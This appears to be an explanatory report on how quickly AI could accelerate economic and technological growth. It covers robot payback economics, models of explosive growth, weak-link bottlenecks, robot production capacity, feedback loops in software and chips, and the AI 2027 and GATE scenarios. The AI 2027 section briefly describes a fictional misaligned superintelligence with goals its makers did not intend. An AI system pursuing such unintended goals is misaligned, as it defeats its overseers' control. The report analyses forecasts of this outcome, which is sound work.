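Published estimates of the returns are much higher. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, consider a robot that costs $100,000, about the price of the best humanoids at the time, and pays for itself in under six months. They expect such returns to attract so much outside money that, at first, only the speed of manufacturing would limit growth. In an example from Binder (2026), *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, a $30,000 robot that replaces $30-an-hour workers around the clock pays for itself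 in six weeks.

These figures apply to the first robots, which compete with human wages. As robots multiply, customers will pay less for their work, and halving their earnings is enough to stop growth (last row of the table). But robots would also become cheaper to build once other robots did most of the building. In the long run, the speed of the loop depends less on prices than on how much labour, steel, electricity and machinery it takes to make one more robot.

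The calculation so far has assumed that each robot earns the same amount every year, which makes growth exponential. Growth accelerates if the robots and the AI that runs them also contribute to research. For the US economy as a whole, estimates by Bloom and his co-authors imply that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25%. Suppose each doubling of the fleet brings that gain. After the first doubling, a robot earns $50,000 a year instead of $40,000, and annual growth rises from 20% to 30%. The first four doublings take 3.8, 2.6, 2.0 and 1.5 years. This is the productivity loop in Todd's table of the two camps.

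### The case for explosive growth

The most thorough review of these arguments is by Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. They call growth explosive if world output in one year is at least 30% above its highest level in any earlier year. In their first model, AI can do all human work and growth accelerates if

returns to scale in production + returns to research > 1

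The returns to research are 0.32, which corresponds to the 25% gain above, so the returns to scale only need to exceed 0.68. That means doubling all the machines and AI workers must raise output by at least 60%. The software loop needs returns to research above 1 because its chips are fixed. In this model, the physical inputs grow too, so much weaker returns to research are enough.

The model also fits economic history fairly well. Growth accelerated as long as better technology supported a larger population, and it stopped accelerating in the twentieth century as population growth slowed. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge rival theories in which institutions matter most.

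Their second model has no technological progress at all. Output grows by more than 30% a year if

cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × (share of output saved)^(10/7)

The computing hardware for an AI as productive as an average US worker would cost about $15,000, if one estimate of how much computation a human brain performs is right. A saving rate of 20%, which is historically normal for Western countries, would then be enough. If the brain performs ten times as much computation, the hardware would cost $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produces. But hardware prices halve about every 2.5 years, so the condition gets easier to meet.

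The $15,000 doesn't include the robot's body. The same formula requires a saving rate of 43% with a $30,000 body and 83% with a $100,000 body, the price Erdil and Besiroglu give for an industrial welding robot. The formula also assumes that AI workers wear out slowly. If 30% wore out each year, the required saving rate would double from 20% to 40%, and the chip in their cost estimate runs for only three years. The 30% growth result is therefore much better supported for cheap, durable robots than for the robots on sale today.

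Erdil and Besiroglu then consider nine objections and judge how likely each is to prevent explosive growth.

| Objection | Their main reply | Likely to prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | The gains are too large for a lasting worldwide ban | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or capital runs short | Energy use could grow about 1,000-fold and built-up land almost 100-fold | Unlikely |
| Automation is slow | It should take 30 to 40 years at most, and the last tasks bring the largest gains | Unlikely |
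| AI is too unreliable to use widely | People would have to keep a large share of tasks | Unlikely |
| Statistics miss the growth | Official estimates of output have shown little bias | Unlikely |
| Research is harder than expected | More AI workers raise output even without new technology | Very unlikely |
| People prefer human services | Such services would have to be a large share of the economy | Very unlikely |
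| Electricity and computers didn't speed up growth | Neither let people produce more labour by investing | Very unlikely |
| Physical laws limit production | The limits are too far away to matter this century | Very unlikely |

Erdil and Besiroglu still give explosive growth this century only about even odds, even if AI can do nearly all human work. Small chances that each objection is right can add up. If each of the five objections in the "unlikely" group had an independent 13% chance of being right, there would be a 50% chance that at least one was. They think the objections are correlated, because very capable AI would find ways around several of them at once.

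Shortages are harder to assess than the table suggests. Economic growth is roughly 30 times as fast as it was in the agricultural era, and population growth became a new bottleneck during that acceleration. Erdil and Besiroglu use this history to estimate a 40% chance that another bottleneck will appear before growth speeds up by another factor of ten, but they lower the estimate after looking at particular resources. China has sustained growth of around 10% a year and briefly reached 15%, so 30% would be only twice a rate already reached.

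Another common objection is that people who lose their jobs to robots can't buy what the robots make. 80,000 Hours replies that wages would first rise in the jobs that AI could not yet do, and that savings and welfare would then support spending. Investor demand could also keep the robot loop going, since much of its output is machinery for making more machinery.

### How quickly an economy could copy itself

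Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates the speed of the loop from physical inputs, using US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment it holds. Binder replaces the workers with robots and chips, then calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand together if they reinvested all their output.

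With 2017 production methods and no new technology, output could double about once a year. Even with construction delays, it would double in well under two years. If robots and chips cost ten times as much, the doubling time would barely change, because they make up a small part of total output. If people consumed half of the output, it would double every 20 months.

The first doubling would take longer because today's economy has few robots and too few machine tools to make them. In Binder's simulations, total production takes several years to double. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and then again in two. Robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years.

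Raw materials would slow the loop very little. Mining accounts for only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its costs would have a small effect. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold, and expects the climate to limit the use of coal and gas. An economy that relied on solar power, nuclear power and batteries instead would double about every two years.

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) also predicts that energy will limit the number of robots before raw materials do. According to 80,000 Hours, it estimates that 5% of the solar energy reaching Earth could run 100 trillion robots as efficient as the human body. But repeated doubling would use up that energy quickly, because a thousandfold rise in energy use takes only ten doublings. That would take ten years at one doubling a year, or twenty at one every two years. After that,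 production could keep growing only if it used energy more efficiently or drew on energy from space.

The loop could also become faster than Binder's estimate as technology improves. Fruit flies reproduce in about a week, and MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that industry could grow about that fast if people learned to build useful machines that copied themselves as quickly.

Binder's calculation depends on his claim that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate machinery. People have operated machines remotely since the 1940s, to handle radioactive material and later to perform surgery, so the hardware can do skilled work when controlled well. But these operators have human reflexes and a lifetime of experience handling objects. An AI would have to learn those skills, and some of the data it needs can come only from the physical world.

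### The weak-links argument

If robots never master certain tasks, those tasks may come to dominate the economy. Everything machines do gets cheaper, so the remaining human work becomes relatively expensive and takes up most spending. Economists call this the Baumol effect, or cost disease. In a 2019 paper, Aghion, Jones and Jones modelled AI as a continuation of automation and showed that such bottlenecks could keep growth low. They also found that growth could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

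Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the tasks that hold back output "weak links". As with chips and researchers in the software loop, the key number is the elasticity of substitution, σ, here between tasks. If σ is below 1, making some tasks infinitely productive raises total output only by a factor of

(1 / share of the economy that is left)^(σ/(1−σ))

They set σ at 0.3. At that value, unlimited software would raise output by less than 1%, because software accounts for about 2% of the US economy. If cognitive work worth a third of the economy became infinitely productive, output would rise by 18%. Jones (2026) gives a historical parallel in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. The number of transistors in a pocket device has grown about 100 million-fold since the early 1970s, but computing's share of the economy has stayed at a few per cent because computing prices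 fell so quickly.

These calculations assume that workers stay on their current tasks. If AI took over those tasks, workers could move to the remaining ones, and Erdil and Besiroglu use a formula that accounts for this. The table shows how much total output would rise if machines could do an unlimited amount of work on 90% of tasks and nothing could speed up the other 10%.

| σ | Workers stay in their jobs | Workers move to the remaining tasks |
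|---|---|---|
| 0 | no gain | 10-fold |
| 0.3 | 2.7-fold | 27-fold |
| 0.5 | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 0.7 | 215-fold | 2,150-fold |

With σ at 0.3, output therefore rises 2.7-fold if the workers can't move and 27-fold if they can. A 27-fold rise would mean explosive growth if it happened within about 12.5 years, but over 80 years it would average only about 4% a year. After the transition, growth would slow to the pace at which people improve at the remaining tasks.

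The value of σ is uncertain. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87, but those estimates are for capital and labour, not individual tasks. They also warn that assuming unlimited machine work exaggerates the gains. If AI multiplied the work done on every task by ten, output would rise tenfold at most, even with full automation.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate how automation might unfold over time. Their model lets workers move between tasks and includes a feedback loop in which automation leads to new ideas, which lead to more automation. They calibrate it to the US private sector since 1950, where they estimate that machines have improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the simulation, annual growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been without the acceleration.

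In a second simulation, the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, and growth becomes infinite around 2060. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth reaches 13% by 2040 in a later version of the results. It expects at least 30% by then, because it expects automation to come sooner. Jones describes the result as an explosion, but a slow one. Even a model built around weak links can therefore produce something fairly close to what this report calls a slow takeoff.

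The historical estimates have a serious weakness. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks each industry automated, and they call this measurement "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half their estimate, the estimated advantage of machines falls from 3.6 points a year to a minimum of 0.1. The paper is also preliminary, so its numbers may change.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) argues that the model leaves out much of what is new about AI. In the model, new ideas improve machines across all tasks, whereas companies would direct their research at the most valuable bottlenecks. The model also has no digital workers whose numbers grow with investment, and no separate loop in which AI improves AI. Adding these features would probably speed up growth, but Coey doesn't model by how much.

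Defenders of explosive growth reply more generally that weak links are a reason to doubt full automation rather than the growth that would follow it. Jones and Tonetti's model supports this, because growth in it explodes when machines can do every task. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches a similar result even with steeply diminishing returns to data. Its model economy can achieve full automation and unlimited output in finite time if it keeps accumulating both data and capital.

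The reply is correct, but it doesn't help much with forecasting the next few decades. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, the growth paths with full and incomplete automation are indistinguishable for 75 years. Growth over that period depends on how quickly machines take over tasks, which the reply doesn't address.

Where the weak links are also matters. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep doing for a long time include helping a patient with dementia, running a kindergarten, playing professional sport, negotiating a delicate deal and rewiring a renovated building. Most of these have little to do with making robots. Binder argues that physical production could expand enormously even if people still did all the childcare, because a robot factory doesn't need childcare to grow. Even if 5% of the tasks in the robot loop itself still required people, workers freed from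 the other 95% could move to those tasks and supply enough labour for a twentyfold expansion.

Measured economic output might therefore grow modestly while the production of machines and weapons exploded. Weak links are a strong argument against a rapid, broad rise in living standards, which depend partly on care and personal services, but a weaker argument against an industrial explosion, unless repair, construction or another essential part of the loop is hard to automate.

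Physical work in general might be such a part. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) takes its name from the observation that many physical skills are harder for computers than reasoning. In its example, physical tasks require ten million times as much computing power as cognitive ones. With computing power growing about 22% a year, machines take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. These numbers are only illustrative, and computing power has been growing much faster than that. If it tripled every year, machines would take over cognitive work after 2 years and physical work after 17. But few forecasters would expect tripling to last 17 years without rapid growth in the wider economy.

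### How far robots have come

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), an Epoch AI report, gives production figures that show the loop of robots building robots is still at an early stage. In 2025, manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids, 81,000 four-legged robots and 570,000 robotic arms. They also made 33 million wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners, and 16 million drones.

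Humanoid production has been doubling every six months, but from a tiny base, and Denain and Rivière consider the trend unreliable. Most humanoids can do little useful work, so most buyers want them for research or marketing. Four-legged robots are a better sign of real demand because companies use them for inspection and security. Their production doubles every ten months, and the cheapest now cost about $1,600. Production of robotic arms, which factories have used the longest, takes about eight years to double.

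Robots have become more dexterous. Binder reports that AI systems trained on recordings of people operating machines can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. But the growth models assume robots that could take over a worker's whole job, and a robot that can do selected tasks like these is still far from that. How buyers use humanoids suggests that few machines come close.

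*When will androids outnumber humans?*, a November 2026 paper, distinguishes several stages in the growth of a robot population. At first, robots exist only because human-run industry keeps making them. Later they help make more robots but contribute less than human-run industry does. Once robots do most of the production, their numbers may level off or keep growing until they exceed the human population, depending on whether further growth makes production harder or easier. Humanoids are clearly at the first stage. Industrial arms already help make other robots, but people still run the factories.

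Even if robots suddenly became good enough, it would take time to expand production. A new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China, or six to nine at the fastest, and at least two years in most Western countries. Converting a car plant in those Western countries can take as little as six to ten months. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Existing suppliers make enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if no other industry uses any.

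Denain and Rivière estimate how many humanoid robots could be built if demand soared at the end of 2027. They think production of 1.5 to 3 million a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. These estimates assume human-run factories and leave out robots that build robots. If production stayed at 10 million a year and each robot lasted five years, the robot population would level off at 50 million, less than a third the size of the US workforce. To transform the economy, robots that build robots would have to push the total far beyond that.

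80,000 Hours suggests that converted car factories could make 100 million to a billion human-sized robots a year. Denain and Rivière estimate that a humanoid takes about as much factory space to build as a car, so converting all the plants that now make 90 million cars a year would yield roughly 80 million robots a year. Even that would require about 160 times today's supply of reducers. Reducers are not exotic, and a determined effort could expand their supply quickly, but conversion would take much longer than just replacing the machinery in the car plants.

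### Whether governments could stop it

Governments could slow the loop by limiting large AI training runs, requiring people to supervise certain work or refusing permits for factories and power plants. Binder doubts they could stop it. If one US state banned the robots, manufacturers could move to a neighboring state, and if one country banned them, its rivals would gain a much larger industrial base. If output doubled every year, a country that started two years late would have a quarter of the leader's production.

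Erdil and Besiroglu compare AI to nuclear weapons, which international agreements have limited but not eliminated. They also cite Britain's attempt to keep the machinery of the industrial revolution at home by banning skilled workers from emigrating and restricting exports of machines. People frequently smuggled both out between the 1780s and the 1840s, when the government repealed the bans.

A modern ban might be easier to enforce at first. A skilled mechanic could copy a textile machine, but a robot economy needs advanced chips from a handful of companies and large power plants that are hard to hide. Erdil and Besiroglu agree that AI's need for vast computing power makes it easier to regulate, though they expect this advantage to shrink as algorithms and chips improve. An agreement among the few countries that control the supply of chips could therefore delay an industrial explosion by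 years, even if it could not prevent one. That would give people much more time to prepare for a loop that might double output every year or two.

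## What happens when the loops run together

Better algorithms, better chips and more chips all add to the same supply of AI labour, so progress in one loop helps the others. Forethought has roughly estimated how long each loop takes, how likely it is to accelerate, and how much it could raise effective compute before reaching physical limits.

| | Software | Chip technology | Chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
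| Main delay | About 3 months to train a new model | Months to fit new technology into factories, many months to print the chips | Years to build factories |
| Chance that this loop accelerates by itself | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Chance of acceleration when the loops to the left run too | | 75% | 90% |
| Room to raise effective compute | 12 orders of magnitude | 6 | 5 |

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the three loops together have room for 23 tenfold increases. The percentages are the authors' judgements about what the technology would allow if nobody intervened. The percentages don't account for regulation or conflict, so the overall chances of acceleration are lower than these figures.

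The physical limits are just as uncertain. For software, Forethought gives 13 orders of magnitude in the summary of its paper and 12 in the body. It assumes that AI will first match top human experts after a training run of 10^29 calculations. A person learns with about 10^24, so AI could gain five orders of magnitude by learning as efficiently as a person. The other seven of the 12 are a guess at how far software could go beyond the brain. The figure for chip production covers only energy captured on Earth, and using all the sun's output would add nine more orders of magnitude. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) is a rough research note on these limits, published for feedback.

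A loop has more time to speed up when its limits are distant. In the slowest example of an accelerating software loop above, efficiency had to rise 100,000-fold before progress was ten times as fast, which would use up five of the 12 orders of magnitude. Forethought thinks effective compute could conceivably end up doubling every day. At that rate, a thousandfold increase would take ten days, compared with about three years at the recent growth rate of about tenfold a year.

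*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) explains why acceleration is more likely when the loops run together. It adds up the returns to research effort, r, for all the running loops and expects acceleration if the total exceeds 1. Two loops can therefore accelerate together even if neither could alone.

However, the loops are likely to be strong or weak together. If extra compute does little to make AI more intelligent, both chip loops are weaker, and if extra intelligence does little for research, all three are. If the software and chip technology loops were independent, the chance that at least one accelerated by itself would already be 82.5%, so the estimate of 75% for the two together implies a fairly strong correlation. Correlation also makes both very fast acceleration and no acceleration more likely.

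### Why software would probably come first

Forethought expects AI to take over software research first, then chip technology, and finally chip production. Software research happens entirely on computers. AI companies can generate the training data for it themselves and observe their own researchers' work in detail. They also have the strongest incentive to start there, because it produces results soonest.

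Chip research is mostly thinking too, but its tasks are more varied and harder for AI to learn. Chip production comes last because it requires physical work along the whole supply chain, from mines to factories, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI to advance.

Even if AI took over software and chip research on the same day, software would pull ahead. Suppose a new model takes three months and a new generation of chips takes a year. If each new model and each new chip generation brought a 50% gain, software would improve fivefold in the time it took chips to improve by half. Forethought expects companies to use up the quickest improvements first and then move on to slower ones, such as chip designs that existing factories can make. It also expects them to use AI to shorten the delays.

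AI takes over the work in this order, but the loops start to matter in a different one. People have been running a weak version of the chip production loop for years, so any software explosion would start when compute was already growing quickly.

The boundaries between the loops are also blurred. Forethought describes the division into three loops as natural but somewhat arbitrary. Some software improvements are slow, such as algorithms designed for chips that nobody has built yet, and some chip improvements are fairly quick.

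### Loops that are too weak alone

Two loops can accelerate together because they share an AI workforce. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which the amount of AI labour equals software quality times the number of chips times the quality of each chip. Doubling the quality of both software and chips therefore quadruples the amount of AI labour.

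Suppose AI does all the research on software and on chips, the number of chips is fixed, and r is 0.6 for both. Each doubling of cumulative research then makes software 1.52 times as good (2^0.6). If only software improves, AI labour grows 1.52-fold, which is less than the doubling that produced it, so progress slows down. If chips also improve 1.52-fold, AI labour grows 2.3-fold, which is more than a doubling, so progress speeds up even though either loop alone would slow down.

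The same example can be written as a table of elasticities. With λ = 0.6 and β = 1 for both kinds of research, r is 0.6.

| | Software gets 1% better | Chips get 1% better |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of software progress | +0.6% | +0.6% |
| Speed of chip progress | +0.6% | +0.6% |

"Speed" here means the amount of improvement per year, not the percentage growth rate. If software alone gets 10% better, the yearly improvement rises by only about 6%, so the percentage growth rate falls. If both get 10% better, the yearly improvement in each rises by about 12%, so the growth rate rises.

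With more sectors and unequal numbers, the test uses the table's dominant eigenvalue. For one particular mix of improvements, each sector's progress speeds up by the same multiple of its own improvement. That multiple is the dominant eigenvalue, and growth accelerates if it exceeds 1. Here it is 1.2. If better chips did nothing for software research, it would drop to 0.6 and growth would not accelerate, even if better software still helped to design chips.

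Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill illustrate accelerating growth with a precedent from human history. The world's population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people could farm more land, and they came up with better ways to farm it. The larger population produced these ideas faster, and without them the extra labour would have run into a shortage of land.

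A software loop too weak to accelerate still amplifies growth in hardware. If AI does all the software research, r is 0.6, and the supply of chips grows at a steady rate, the Jones equation implies that software eventually doubles 1.5 times for every doubling of chips. The general formula is r/(1−r), so at an r of 0.9 software would double nine times for every doubling of chips. Most of the progress would then come from software, but that progress would slow down if the supply of chips stopped growing, so it would be hard to say whether software or hardware was driving the takeoff.

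### How much automation it would take

In slides on an earlier version of the model, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, reduce the condition to a single line. Growth becomes explosive if

(share of goods production) + 0.5 × (share of general research) + (share of software research) + 5 × (share of chip research) > 1

Each share is the fraction of that sector's human tasks that AI has taken over. The number in front of each share reflects the returns in that sector. Chip research has the largest number because its past returns were so high. General research, which covers technology in the rest of the economy, has the smallest.

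| What AI does | Goods | General research | Software research | Chip research | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.3% of tasks in every sector | 0.133 | 0.067 | 0.133 | 0.667 | 1 |
| All software research and nothing else | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All software research, 5% of everything else | 0.05 | 0.025 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.325 |
| The same, with lower returns to software research | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.825 | 0.25 | 1.15 |

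Full automation of software research would, by itself, bring the economy just up to the threshold. The last row uses an r of 0.825, which comes from the chess program Stockfish. With returns that low, the software loop by itself would die out, but if AI also did 5% of the work elsewhere, growth would still become explosive.

The first row matches the best-known result. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report that AI needs to take over only 13% of tasks for growth to become explosive, if it does so equally in every sector. At 8%, long-run growth just doubles. The effect rises steeply because each gain feeds the next. Loops with a combined strength of 0.5 double the growth that outside inputs such as population would produce alone, and loops with a combined strength of 0.9 multiply it by ten.

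Two-thirds of the total in the first row comes from chip research, so the 13% depends heavily on the returns there. If thinking accounted for only half of those returns, as in the earlier example, the 5 in the formula would become 2.5 and the threshold would rise to 20%. At 1.25, the threshold would be 27%. According to the summary, automating a task in chip research counts about ten times as much as automating one in goods production, but the slides imply a factor of five. They imply a factor of ten only when chip research is compared with general research.

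The threshold is also low because the model sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at exactly 1, which rules out the weak links that Jones and Tonetti describe. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important. They show that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough, but it then depends on automation outpacing the bottlenecks rather than on crossing a one-off threshold of 13%.

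The timing also remains uncertain even if the loops pass the threshold. If they are only just strong enough, the explosion may take many decades. In a simple simulation with full automation of software research and 5% elsewhere, Davidson and colleagues find a singularity within six years, but the simulation leaves out the bottlenecks. Ord's objection about minimum generation times applies here too, so the six-year result is better read as a sign that growth could become very fast.

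The result is most convincing as a correction to arguments that consider only software. An r below 1 does not rule out acceleration if AI is also improving chips. But acceleration that depends on the chip loops can't begin until they take effect, so it would look more like a slow takeoff, at least at first.

### Feedback through revenue

Cunningham and colleagues, whose work builds on this model, add the money that AI earns. In their extended version, progress accelerates if three terms add up to more than 1:

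- The core software loop.
- An indirect economic loop, in which the money pays for training compute and data, which raise capabilities without any change in the algorithms.
- A direct economic loop, in which the money pays for chips that run experiments and AI researchers, which improve the algorithms.

Both economic terms are zero if better AI earns no extra money. Both also rest on the assumption that purchases of chips and data grow in proportion to revenue. "Revenue" can mean the income of one company or the output of a whole economy, so an AI company could benefit from these loops long before they showed up in economic statistics.

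Cunningham and colleagues have not yet estimated the full condition, but rough arithmetic shows how much the economic terms could matter. Suppose AI companies' revenue triples in a year while the capabilities index rises by 15 points, close to the recent pace of both. If better models caused all of that growth, each point would raise revenue by about 8%. Multiplying that by the elasticity of 6.5 between training compute and capabilities gives about 0.5 for training compute alone. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the core loop at a little under 0.6, so the sum would be just over 1.

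If better models caused only half of the growth in revenue, the sum would be about 0.8, before counting data and the chips used for research. The true effect is unknown, but a software loop that is well below the threshold by itself could be part of a system that is close to it. Cunningham and colleagues left the economic loops out of their calibration partly because the larger ones work more slowly.

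### Gradual, bumpy and rapid paths

Adding a loop can't make acceleration less likely, so Forethought's percentages also show how many loops it would need. They imply a 50% chance that software is enough, a 25% chance that acceleration also needs better chips, and a 15% chance that it needs robots to make more chips as well. In the remaining 10% of cases, progress doesn't accelerate even with all three. Acceleration is therefore about as likely to need only software as to need hardware too, though these figures rest on the same guesses as the originals.

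Forethought describes three paths that it finds fairly plausible. In the gradual path, the software and chip technology loops are too weak, even together, to accelerate progress, so acceleration has to wait for AI and robots to take over chip production. At first, progress is no faster than it was between 2020 and 2024. It then speeds up and eventually becomes extremely fast, because the physical limits are so far away. The driver and early years of this path fit a slow takeoff, but its final stage could be as fast as anything in the fast-takeoff scenarios.

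The bumpy path begins with a rapid software explosion that fades after a roughly thousandfold gain. That is about three years of progress at the recent rate, and Forethought equates it with one jump like that from GPT-2 to GPT-3. It is also about the size of the explosion that Davidson and Houlden considered most likely. The chip loops start later, slowly at first, and then accelerate.

If software then stopped improving and compute grew 2.5-fold a year, the next thousandfold gain would take about seven and a half years. This takeoff would look fast if measured over only the first year and slow over the following decade. Which description is more useful depends on what AI can do when the software explosion ends. If AI is already far beyond human ability, most of what the fast camp expects has happened. If it is still roughly at human level, most of the takeoff is still to come, and its pace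 will depend on chips.

The bumpy path is the hardest to classify as fast or slow, but it may be one of the more likely outcomes. It requires only that r for software start above 1 and fall below it fairly early, as the best ideas run out. Forethought notes that there has been little strategic thinking about either the gradual or the bumpy path, in which vastly superhuman AI arrives only after long delays and a large industrial expansion.

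On the rapid path, a software explosion brings at least six orders of magnitude of improvement, or six years of progress at the recent rate, within months. The resulting AI finds ways to print chips and build factories much faster, so the chip loops take over before software progress has noticeably slowed. This path most closely matches the fast column of Todd's table, though hardware still provides much of the total growth.

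The rapid path requires both a strong software loop and new AI that can remove physical delays. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* describes very fast AI improvement as quite plausible once AI does all AI research, but questions whether a shortage of highly capable workers is what holds back new physical technology. If chip factories still took years to build after a millionfold improvement in software, the rapid path would become a bumpy one with a much larger first stage.

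## Two worked scenarios: AI 2027 and the GATE model

Forethought only outlines its rapid and gradual paths, but each has a more detailed counterpart. *AI 2027*, a narrative forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, follows OpenBrain, a fictional AI company, along a path close to the rapid one. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a computer model of the world economy in which AI advances only as fast as people invest in it, produces results closer to the gradual path.

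### AI 2027's takeoff forecast

In the AI 2027 scenario, AI agents do most of OpenBrain's research by mid-2027 and make its progress ten times as fast. They then create Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher. By the end of the year, a misaligned superintelligence exists, with goals that differ from those its makers intended.

The pace of these events rests on a companion paper. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, take it as given that AI can do all of OpenBrain's coding in March 2027, and they estimate how long the rest would take. They assume that training compute stays fixed, so every gain has to come from software. The forecast has four milestones:

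- A superhuman coder does the coding in AI research as well as the company's best engineer and 30 times as fast. With 5% of its compute, the company can run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human researchers.
- A superhuman AI researcher does the same for all AI research, including the choice of experiments.
- A superintelligent AI researcher surpasses the best human researcher by twice as much as that person surpasses the company's median researcher. The scale is logarithmic, so if the best person is three times as productive as the median, this AI is nine times as productive as the best person.
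- Artificial superintelligence has a similar advantage in every cognitive task.

| Milestone | Speed of software progress, compared with people alone | Years people alone would need to reach the next milestone | Median date | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 times | 4, with a 15% chance of 0 | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 times | 19 | July 2027 | August 2027 |
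| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 times | 95 | November 2027 | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 times | | April 2028 | December 2027 |

The calendar dates follow from the two middle columns. People would need 19 years to get from a superhuman researcher to a superintelligent one. At 25 times human speed that would take nine months, but the speed climbs to 250 along the way. If it climbs exponentially from a to b, as Kokotajlo and Lifland assume, then

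calendar years = (human-only years / a) × (1 − a/b) / ln(b/a)

This gives 0.3 years for the 19-year step and 0.16 years, or about two months, for the 95-year step. The three median gaps add up to nine months, but the median for the whole takeoff is 13 months because each step has some chance of taking much longer. The 80% range for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100, so even this forecast implies at least a 10% chance that software alone would not produce superintelligence this century.

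### Where the numbers come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that the forecast relies substantially on intuition. They guess that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times as fast but research only five times as fast, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to test. The fivefold figure combines several smaller guesses. One is that a company that could write code almost instantly might give all its chips to one urgent project at a time, making research 1.5 to 3 times as fast.

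The same method gave a speedup of 417 times for a superhuman researcher, which AI 2027 rejects as too high. It concedes that this is also a reason to lower its estimate for the coder. For the researcher it settles on 25, after two other methods gave 26 and 24. One starts from researchers who work 30 times as fast with the same chips, then adjusts for the number, quality and similarity of the copies. The other starts from the guesses of five current or former employees of leading AI companies.

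They found the agreement between these methods surprising, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because both methods multiply by 2.5 to account for every copy being as good as the company's best researcher. That number comes from a survey of eight of their friends who work or have worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

The higher speeds depend on AI getting better at choosing experiments, since the supply of chips is fixed. In the same small survey, the median respondent thought that a company whose staff all had the research judgement of its best people would progress 3.25 times as fast as one whose staff all had median judgement. Two improvements of that size would multiply the speed by about ten, from 25 to 250. Kokotajlo and Lifland see no sign that returns to better judgement fall off sharply at the top of the human range. But differences between colleagues at one company are weak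 evidence about AI with better judgement than any person.

AI 2027 also cites AI's better judgement in response to Amdahl's law, under which the steps that AI can't speed up limit the overall speedup. Suppose running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI can't make each experiment faster. Progress could still more than double if AI chose much more informative experiments, because fewer would be needed.

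The 19-year figure comes from an argument about diminishing returns. When AI matches OpenBrain's median researcher, the field will have built up about ten years' worth of research at the 2025 pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that people would need another five years to match the best researcher, which raises the total by half, to 15 years. The next milestone is twice as far away on their scale, so the total must rise by half twice more, to about 34 years, which is 19 more than 15.

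They calculate that this implies that r, the returns to research effort, is about 4. Davidson's more recent central estimate is 1.2. The next table repeats their calculation with different values of r but keeps their other assumptions.

| r | Years people would need to go from superhuman to superintelligent researcher | Calendar time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19 | 4 months |
| 2.3 | 60 | 11 months |
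| 1.2 | 520 | 8 years |

With Davidson's value, this one step would take longer than the entire takeoff in *AI 2027*. The comparison is rough because Kokotajlo and Lifland's r measures the value of AI's research work, whereas Davidson's mainly measures efficiency. Eight years is also too long if companies keep buying chips. Still, changing this one number brings their forecast much closer to a slow takeoff.

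They defend the higher value by questioning how researchers usually measure progress, which is by how much less compute a new algorithm needs to match an old model. They would also measure how much more compute an old algorithm would need to match a new model, which they suspect could be enormous. They argue that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years without matching the best chess programs. This is a fair reason to think that the usual estimates are too low, but it doesn't show by how much, which is hard to measure.

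### How GATE works

GATE represents the whole economy as if one planner ran it for everybody's long-term benefit. Each year the planner divides the world's output among consumption, ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, AI chips, and research on hardware and software. The chips and the research increase effective compute. The planner uses some of this compute to train AI to do more kinds of work, and the rest to run more digital workers. Their work raises output, and the planner reinvests part of the increase.

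In GATE, the share of tasks that AI can automate rises with the amount of computation used to train it. If AI begins to take over new tasks at 10^28 training calculations and needs 10^34 to automate everything, each tenfold increase between those points automates another sixth of the tasks that people did at the start. Developers can also compensate for a smaller model by running it for longer. With the default settings, a hundredfold increase in running time substitutes for a tenfold increase in training, up to a limit.

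In the GATE model, tasks differ only in difficulty. A digital worker on the hardest task needs a billion times as much computing power as one on the easiest. The model doesn't separate physical work from cognitive work. Its designers list this as a limitation because AI has advanced more slowly in the physical world.

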